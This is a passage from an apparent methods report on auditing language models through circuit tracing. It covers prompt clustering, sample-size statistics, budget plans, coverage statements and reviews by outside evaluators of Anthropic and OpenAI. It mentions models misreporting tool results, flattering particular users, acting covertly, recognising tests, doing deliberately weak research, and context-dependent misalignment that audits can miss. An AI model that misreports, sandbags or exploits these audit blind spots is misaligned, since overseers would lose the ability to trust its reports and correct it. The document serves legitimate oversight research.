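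These templates were different sentence structures, not paraphrases. In some, the verb agrees with the first noun, and in others with the most recent one, so it isn't very surprising that the model handles them differently. Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can express a task in countless templates. They also tested sparse models, which are trained to have few connections, since this might have forced the templates to share a circuit. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average Jaccard index between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary one with similar performance.

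Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they defined the circuit as the 10% of units with the most estimated influence on the answer. They then calculated what share of each circuit's units appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

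The 88.6% is less reassuring than it looks, because almost any prompt would give much the same circuit in Gemma 2 2B. A circuit there contained 24 units, of which 20–24 on average were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Switching off another task's circuit also reduced accuracy nearly as much as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points across the five models. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points, so the neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks.

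For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders, which are closer to what an auditor sees in an attribution graph. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's circuit consisted of features shared by at least half of the prompts, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. The figure for features ranged from 2% to 41% across tasks.

The other May study, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI judges, which are language models that score text. The researchers traced how five models with 7–27 billion parameters rate text from 1 to 5. On two of the models, they tested whether the circuits stay the same when the prompt's wording changes. One version reworded only the instruction, and another also renamed labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". For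 comparison, they split the original prompts into random halves and traced a circuit from each. The table shows the Jaccard index for the 100 most influential edges.

| Model and task | Two halves of the same data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 62% | 74% | 48% |
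| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The average overlaps of 62% and 65% support this, but rewording had the larger effect in four of the six cases. The halves of the data also contained fewer than 100 pairs of prompts each, so some of the difference between their circuits is noise that a larger sample would reduce. Renaming labels had a clearer effect, with an average overlap of only 42%. An auditor who varies the instruction but keeps the same layout could easily overestimate how stable a circuit is.

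### Why the results differ

The choice of unit matters most. Li and Subramani got 88.6% or 3.9% from the same models and prompts, depending on the unit. Large units hide differences because an MLP block or an attention head can perform several functions. If Franco and colleagues had compared only which heads GPT-2 used, they might have missed that one head receives different signals in the two families.

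Comparing individual features can exaggerate the differences between prompts, because some features have to change with the subject. A prompt about Oakland needs features for California where a prompt about Dallas needs features for Texas, even if the model uses the same two steps for both. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports a transfer rate of 64% for early-layer features on such prompts, while later features tended to specialise in producing a particular word. The study covers only five prompts and includes no interventions, but it suggests that auditors should compare the role of each step as well as the list of features.

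Franco et al. and Wu et al. compared circuits from individual prompts, whereas Feldhus et al. averaged over many prompts before comparing wordings. Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts, so the higher overlap in Feldhus et al.'s judge study doesn't mean that its individual prompts had similar circuits.

Different overlap measures can give different figures for the same two circuits. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, each has 60% of its edges in common with the other, but the Jaccard index is 60/140, or 43%. Circuit size also affects how much overlap to expect by chance, so an overlap figure means little without the sizes of the circuits. Two random selections of 10% of a model's units have an expected Jaccard index of about 5%, compared with about 33% for two random halves.

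The method for estimating influence can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani applied two such methods to the same task, and the Jaccard index between the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks was only 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. An auditor should therefore use a single method, with the same settings, for all the prompts being compared.

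Model size may not explain the remaining differences. The near-zero overlap comes from a very small model, but the tasks and methods also differed, and larger models aren't always more consistent. On the inference task, Feldhus and colleagues found that the circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 65% in Gemma-3-12B but by only 31% in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model still used many of the same components on both halves, and the researchers suggest that it has several equivalent routes between those components.

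None of the four studies compared transcoder-based attribution graphs or prompts on which a model deceives someone, so auditors will have to measure how much results vary between prompts for the behaviour they are investigating.

### Grouping prompts and testing the mechanism

Auditors can adapt the method of Franco and colleagues. In the tool example, they would start from the prompt they have already traced and write variants that differ in four ways:

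- **Wording**, including layout and labels as well as the instruction.
- **Language**, both of the user's request and of the tool's output.
- **Context**, such as the subject, the tool and how much work comes before the report.
- **Persona**, meaning who the user claims to be and what role the model has.

None of the four studies varied persona, but the AuditBench models that flattered only Anthropic researchers show that persona can matter. It is best to change one thing at a time in some prompt variants, to see which changes matter, and to combine changes at random in the rest.

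The model won't misreport on every variant. Auditors can leave the variants where it doesn't out of the clustering, because there is no false report to explain, but they should record how many there were. If the behaviour disappears whenever the request is in French, the mechanism applies to a narrower range of prompts than the clusters alone suggest.

The next step is to generate a graph for each variant that produces the behaviour and calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of graphs. Software can do this, so nobody has to read the graphs yet. Graphs that are mostly error nodes have too few features to compare, so auditors should set them aside and count them as unread.

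Franco and colleagues used average-linkage clustering. Each circuit starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, where distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index. The auditor has to choose when to stop merging. A reasonable guide is the distance between circuits for prompts that differ only trivially, such as in the numbers being added, because a difference that small probably doesn't indicate another mechanism.

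The auditor then reads one representative graph from each cluster. Franco and colleagues chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. This circuit comes from an actual prompt, unlike an average of the whole cluster. Suppose 240 variants produce clusters of 150, 70 and 14 prompts, and six prompts fit no cluster. The auditor would read the three representatives and the six outliers, since one of them could involve a rare mechanism.

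A cluster shows only that some circuits look alike. To claim that they share a mechanism, the auditor has to test the proposed mechanism by intervening on prompts that weren't used to find it. It is best to set these prompts aside before tracing and to include all the prompts from some templates, because a new prompt from a familiar template is too easy a test.

In the tool example, suppose that suppressing the features for the earlier answer corrects the report on 54 of 60 held-out prompts, each from a different template. The estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. The auditor should also suppress random feature sets of the same size, as Li and Subramani did with other units, to check that the change isn't just due to damaging the model. Matched controls are also useful, since the intervention shouldn't alter reports that were already correct.

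Testing each cluster's mechanism on the other clusters shows whether they are really separate. Wu and colleagues describe two prompts for which the answer depended on which prompt's circuit was tested on the other. One began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other concerned teachers and a parent. Their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. The researchers measured the probability of correct verb forms minus that of incorrect ones. On the senators prompt, this difference was 0.34 with the prompt's own circuit and 0.26 with the teachers circuit. On the teachers prompt, it was 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit but −0.22 with the senators circuit, which means that circuit favoured the wrong form.

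Whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts can also depend on the model. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of shared judging components while a model gave text a high rating, then inserted that activity while the model processed prompts that asked for a verdict such as yes or no. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed a negative verdict to a positive one at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so 97% of the time on one task and at most about 5% on the other four. Such a failure is hard to interpret because the components may represent the judgement differently in the two formats, or later parts of the model may not respond to the inserted activity.

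Auditors should report the raw change in probability as well as any percentage. Researchers often score a circuit by dividing its effect by the full model's effect, and this ratio becomes unstable when the full model's effect is close to zero. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27, but the error rose to about 80 when they added more edges. The worst scores generally came from prompts on which there was almost no effect to reproduce, so an error that large doesn't necessarily mean the circuit failed badly.

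### Prompts that share a template

Near-copies of a prompt add little information to a rate estimate, and the effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number written from each template, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same template. A result is 1 if the mechanism is active and 0 if it isn't.

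The formula comes from the variance of the measured rate. If the *n* results are independent and each has variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. When prompts share templates, each result also has covariance *ρv* with the *m* − 1 others from its template. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which has the same effect as dividing the sample size by that factor.

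Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 prompts, 25 from each of 40 templates, and finds nothing. If the correlation between prompts from the same template is 0.6, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.6 = 15.4, and the 1,000 prompts count as about 65 independent ones. The upper bound for a sample with no findings, roughly 3 divided by the sample size, rises from 0.3% to about 4.6%.

The table shows how the effective sample size and the bound change with the correlation, and how much the auditor gains by spreading the same 1,000 prompts over more templates.

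| Correlation | 40 templates, 25 prompts each | 200 templates, 5 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (0.3%) | 1,000 (0.3%) |
| 0.2 | 172 (1.7%) | 556 (0.5%) |
| 0.6 | 65 (4.6%) | 294 (1.0%) |
| 1 | 40 (7.5%) | 200 (1.5%) |

Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.6, doubling the number of prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 across the 40 templates raises the effective sample size only from 65 to 66. Adding new templates helps much more, although the bound still applies only to the kind of template the auditor sampled, not to deployment traffic.

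The correlation is difficult to estimate. If every result is zero, the results don't vary, so the data contain no information about it. The auditor can't use circuit overlap instead, because a Jaccard index of 0.6 between two circuits doesn't mean that the results have a correlation of 0.6. The auditor could measure the correlation with a planted mechanism, or assume the worst case and count each template as one prompt. Deployment traffic needs the same adjustment if it contains many requests that one company's software generated from a template.

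### Rare pathways and split features

Averaging circuits over many prompts can hide a rare pathway. An edge with an influence of 1 on 2% of prompts and none on the rest averages 0.02, so it ranks below an edge with an influence of 0.05 on every prompt. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Feldhus and colleagues corrected for this because their comparisons raised the rating in half the cases and lowered it in the other half.

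Keeping only the units that most prompts share is no safer. On the name-completion task, Li and Subramani switched off the 256 features that appeared in at least half of Gemma 2 2B's circuits, and the model still got every answer right. When they switched off the top features for each prompt instead, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name varied from prompt to prompt. In an audit, the shared features might similarly represent that the model is reporting on a tool, and the features that make the report false might appear on only a few prompts.

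Auditors should keep the individual graphs and look for strong influences that occur on only a few prompts. In large clusters, the graph furthest from the representative is also worth reading, because two circuits can share most of their edges but differ in an important one.

Feature splitting causes the opposite problem, making one mechanism look like two. An interpretability tool with more features often replaces a general feature with several specialised ones. For example, a feature for failed tool calls might become one for failed calculations and another for failed database queries. If two prompts use the same four-step mechanism but activate different specialised features at two of the steps, their circuits share only two of six distinct features, a Jaccard index of 33%.

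Feature splitting doesn't seem to explain the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. When they repeated the analysis on three tasks with autoencoders that had four times as many features, consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third. They tested only one small model, though, and auditors often work with much larger sets of features.

An intervention can show whether two features are variants of one step. On the calculation prompt, the auditor suppresses the feature for failed calculations and activates the one for failed database queries at a similar strength. If the model makes the same kind of false report, the two features probably have the same function, and the auditor can treat them as one supernode when comparing circuits. If it doesn't, the clusters should stay separate, even if an analyst would give both features the same label.

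## Dividing the budget and writing the coverage statement

At the speeds given earlier, 300 tracing attempts would take one analyst about eight or nine weeks, not counting interventions. Before starting, the auditor has to decide how to divide the attempts among named behaviours, random traffic and an open search. The division determines which claims the auditor can make in the report, and changing it after seeing the first graphs would undermine some of those claims.

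### A plan for 300 attempts

The plan below is for an invented assistant used for chat and coding. The expected numbers are calculated by assuming that a quarter of the graphs are readable.

| Part of the audit | Attempts | Expected readable graphs | Limit on a rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 named behaviours, 10 prompts each | 150 | 38 | None |
| Random traffic | 100 | 25 | About 11% |
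| Items flagged by an open search | 50 | 12 | None |

The 11% bound comes from the formula for samples with no findings. Chance alone could give the auditor as few as about 17 readable graphs in the random part, which would raise the bound to 16%, or as many as about 34, which would lower it to 8%.

If readability is independent between prompts, the probability that all ten graphs for a named behaviour are unreadable is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the auditor can expect at least one readable graph for about 14 of the 15 behaviours. But prompts for the same behaviour tend to fail together. If 65% of graphs are readable for five of the behaviours and only 5% for the other ten, the overall rate is still a quarter, but the auditor can expect at least one readable graph for only about nine behaviours.

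Ten prompts per behaviour is a small sample, and the auditor might prefer to study five behaviours with 30 prompts each. Suppose a mechanism is active on 30% of the trigger prompts for its behaviour, and the auditor finds it whenever it is active and the graph is readable. Each attempt then has a 7.5% chance of success, so the auditor would find the mechanism 54% of the time with ten attempts and 90% of the time with 30. If all 15 behaviours are equally likely to have such a mechanism, the broad plan finds almost twice as many on average, because 15 × 54% is 8.1 and 5 × 90% is 4.5. The narrow plan is better only if the auditor has good reason to think a few behaviours are much more likely or much more harmful than the rest.

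A staged plan can combine the two. The auditor first traces four prompts for each behaviour, then allocates the remaining 90 attempts by a rule written beforehand. In the example with ten difficult behaviours, a behaviour with no readable graph after four attempts is almost certainly one of the difficult ones. Another method, such as activation patching, would probably be more useful for that behaviour than six more graphs.

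The random part doesn't allow this flexibility. The auditor should trace the 100 prompts in random order, so that if time runs out after 60, those 60 are still a random sample. If the auditor traced the shortest prompts first, running out of time would leave longer prompts out of the sample.

### Adjusting the split

These splits are judgements about what each decision requires, and an auditor could reasonably move 20 or 30 attempts either way.

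| Decision | Named behaviours | Random sample | Open search | Limit on a rate if the random part is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | 180 | 40 | 80 | 26% |
| Inquiry into an incident | 240 | 60 | 0 | 18% |
| Periodic check | 90 | 160 | 50 | 7% |

Before a release, the most important question is whether the model could do something severe. No deployment traffic exists yet, so the auditor can draw the random part from replies generated by deployment simulation. A new model may have faults that nobody has seen in earlier ones, which is a reason to give more of the budget to the open search.

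In an incident inquiry, the auditor already knows the behaviour and needs to find its cause. Most attempts go to the incident transcript, its variants and its controls. The random sample should come from comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong, so that the auditor can check whether the same mechanism was active there.

A periodic check is meant to detect change, so it needs a larger random sample and the same selection rules each time. It should also repeat some earlier prompts for named behaviours and add new ones, since the developer may have trained the model on the earlier prompts. When OpenAI's auditing agents discover a failure that its fixed output tests don't cover, the company confirms it and builds a new fixed test for it. A circuit-based auditor could likewise add a mechanism found by open search to the list of named behaviours for the next check.

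METR has argued for periodic checks over checks at release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies, including their most capable internal models. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a check at release would miss that use.

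The split should also depend on how severe the rare harms are. Suppose a model handles a million prompts a day and has two faults. One causes 1 unit of harm on 5% of prompts, or 50,000 units a day. The other causes a million units of harm on one prompt in a million, or a million units a day. With 25 readable random graphs and an analyst who misses nothing, the auditor has a 72% chance of seeing the common fault and a 0.0025% chance of seeing the rare one, which does 20 times as much damage. Doubling the random sample would raise the chance of seeing the rare fault to only 0.005%. If rare and severe harms matter most, the attempts should go to prompts written to trigger them and to transcripts that a screen has flagged.

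Automated reading would change the plan more than any of these considerations. At the annotation costs reported for small models, 10,000 graphs would cost between $500 and $6,000. Most of the extra graphs should come from random traffic, because the upper bound on how often a mechanism occurs there keeps falling as the sample grows, whereas the named behaviours soon run short of good new prompts. If a quarter of the graphs are readable and the software detects 80% of the mechanisms in them, finding no such mechanism in 10,000 graphs would put the upper bound at about 0.15%, provided that unreadable graphs are no more likely to contain the mechanism than readable ones.

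People would then spend their time checking the software's results. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 100 harmless graphs, and an analyst would have to read them all, plus a random sample of the graphs it passed.

### What the statement should contain

A coverage statement should give readers enough information to redo the auditor's calculations and to disagree with the assumptions. It needs to include:

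- the model version, the population of prompts and the dates
- the rules for selecting prompts and target tokens, and when the auditor fixed them
- the number of attempts and readable graphs for each strategy
- any substitutions, and whether they passed the checks
- the sensitivity to planted faults, counting unreadable graphs as misses
- the known threats that the audit didn't test, or for which no graph was readable
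- who chose the prompts, and who could change or withhold the results

Small errors in such a record can favour the developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research. It criticised Anthropic's summary of a survey on how staff used the model, which counted one missing response as negative. An auditor who counts an unread graph as clean makes the same mistake, and could make it 225 times in the 300-attempt plan.

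In a coverage statement, settings matter as well as counts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's advice that evaluators state their statistical uncertainty and document their test configurations, since results can change with details such as the order of answer options. For a circuit-based audit, the configuration includes the transcoder and how heavily the auditor pruned the graphs.

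Here is a sound statement for the invented audit:

> In November 2026, we made 300 attempts to trace version 3.1 of the assistant. We fixed the rules for selecting prompts and target tokens on 30 October, before making any graphs. The developer wrote half of the prompts for named behaviours, and we wrote the other half. We drew the random prompts ourselves. For the 15 named behaviours, 38 of 150 graphs were readable. On two prompts, interventions confirmed that the model misreported a tool's result because an answer it had worked out earlier outweighed the tool's output. We saw no sign of the other mechanisms we had described. We can't say anything about deliberately weak research, slanted advice, flattery or poisoning of training data, because none of the graphs for those behaviours were readable. We also drew 100 replies at random from consumer chats of under 2,000 tokens between 1 and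 14 October. Of these, 25 had readable graphs, and none showed any of the mechanisms we had described. If unreadable graphs are no more likely to contain one, and we missed none, the share of such replies with one of these mechanisms is below about 11% at 95% confidence. If unreadable graphs are five times as likely to contain one, the share could be as high as 45%. The sample excludes agents, API traffic and long conversations. We traced another 50 items flagged by an open search. Twelve had readable graphs, and we found nothing dangerous in them, but this does not limit the rate of any mechanism. In six cases we traced a shortened transcript that had passed our checks. In a blind trial, our procedure for named behaviours found 12 of 20 planted faults and raised no false alarms on ten unaltered models. We did not test for sabotage of government decisions or of other AI developers. The developer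 read this statement before publication and could request redactions, but requested none.

And here is an overstated one about the same audit:

> We examined the model's internal reasoning on 300 prompts covering 15 major risks and real-world use, and found no dangerous mechanisms. We are 95% confident that such mechanisms affect fewer than 1% of the model's responses.

The 1% comes from putting 300 into the formula for samples with no findings. But the formula applies only to prompts that were both randomly drawn and readable, and only 25 of the 300 were. The auditors could not read 225 of the graphs. The "15 major risks" include four behaviours for which the audit produced no evidence, and three of those are hard to trace because they are spread over whole replies. "No dangerous mechanisms" suggests that the auditors would have recognised any danger, but they could look only for what they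 had described or what the search had flagged.

The sound statement is more useful than the overstated one to someone deciding whether to release the model, because it gives them a basis for estimating how likely a mechanism is to exist after a clean search. The blind trial suggests a sensitivity of 60%, so a reader who thought a particular mechanism had a 10% chance of existing should lower that to about 4%. If the sensitivity to natural faults is half as high, the figure is about 7%.

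### How METR has judged Anthropic's claims

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's broader arguments that its models are safe, but no outside reviewer has published a judgement on a coverage statement for circuit tracing. The closest parallel is the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

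The last point is about the sensitivity of Anthropic's methods. The argument from limited capability has a different weakness. It becomes less convincing with each more capable model, so Anthropic can't simply reuse it.

Anthropic's internal report included examples that were left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version alone could not have reached. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during publication.

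Anthropic lists related weaknesses in its August report. Its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, they might recognise tests more often, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The company calls severe misalignment that is active everywhere very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. A circuit-based audit likewise supports a stronger claim about misalignment that is active everywhere, since a mechanism that depends on context might be inactive on all 300 prompts.

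METR has agreed with a conclusion while criticising the evidence before. In its May review, it accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because of its own evaluations, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also agreed that the risk was low, but noted that some misaligned reasoning might escape Anthropic's evaluations.

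With more access, METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up its research. It also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, so readers know something is missing but can't check it.

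A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was also unsure whether current techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now. The reviewer urged developers to fix the weaknesses in their alignment assessments or acknowledge them more clearly.

### What embedded assessors can see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR staff have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. The METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture,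 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

If the excluded customer data includes conversation logs, METR could not draw the random sample for the 300-attempt plan itself and would have to trust Anthropic to do so. Without access to the architecture, METR would probably also depend on Anthropic's tools to make the graphs.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The table also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

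| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no publishing about internal-only models |
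| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is closest to a circuit-based audit but least like an independent check, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. Transluce's task is closest to judging a coverage statement. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

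Like the count of unreadable graphs, these rights help readers see where evidence is missing, but they don't supply it. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi considers all four projects worthwhile but well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

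### Who should choose the prompts

A developer has good reasons to choose the prompts itself. It has the traffic logs, which it often can't share for privacy reasons, and it knows about incidents and odd training results that outsiders don't know about. It can also keep improving a single prompt for weeks, while an outside team may have only six weeks in total. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have been very difficult for anyone outside the company.

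But a developer that also certifies the coverage is assessing its own work, so it can choose prompts it expects to be clean or stop looking once the results are reassuring. Even an honest developer is likely to test for the dangers it thought of during training, which it has already tried to remove. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. The company's experience supports this, since its staff noticed the missing set of cybersecurity transcripts while preparing material for METR.

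Using outside reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. NDTV reports that experts are concerned about companies selecting their own reviewers, and Mother Jones points out that access still depends on company policy. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to criticise. Outside teams can also overlook the same things as the developer if they read the same papers and use the same lists of threats.

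The developer can reasonably propose prompts and describe what it covered, but it should not be the only one to certify the coverage. Several parts of the work are easy to split between the developer and an outside auditor. For the random sample, the developer could list the identifiers of all eligible conversations and publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if any entry is altered. The auditor then supplies the random number used to draw the sample. This prevents the developer from swapping out an awkward conversation afterwards, and the auditor can check this without seeing any customer's messages. The auditor would still have to compare the length of the list with separate records, because the hash can't be used to detect conversations that were left off the list from the start.

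The auditor should also repeat some of the failed traces. Suppose the developer made the graphs and reported 225 of them as unreadable, but a fifth of those were actually readable. Rechecking ten of the 225 at random would expose at least one misreported graph 89% of the time.

For the named behaviours, the developer and an outside team can write prompts separately and compare the problems they find. If the developer finds eight problems, the outsiders find six, and four appear on both lists, the teams have found ten in total. If the searches were independent, the developer would have found about two thirds of all the problems, because it found four of the outsiders' six. That suggests 12 problems altogether, two of them still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same obvious problems, so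 two is better read as a minimum.
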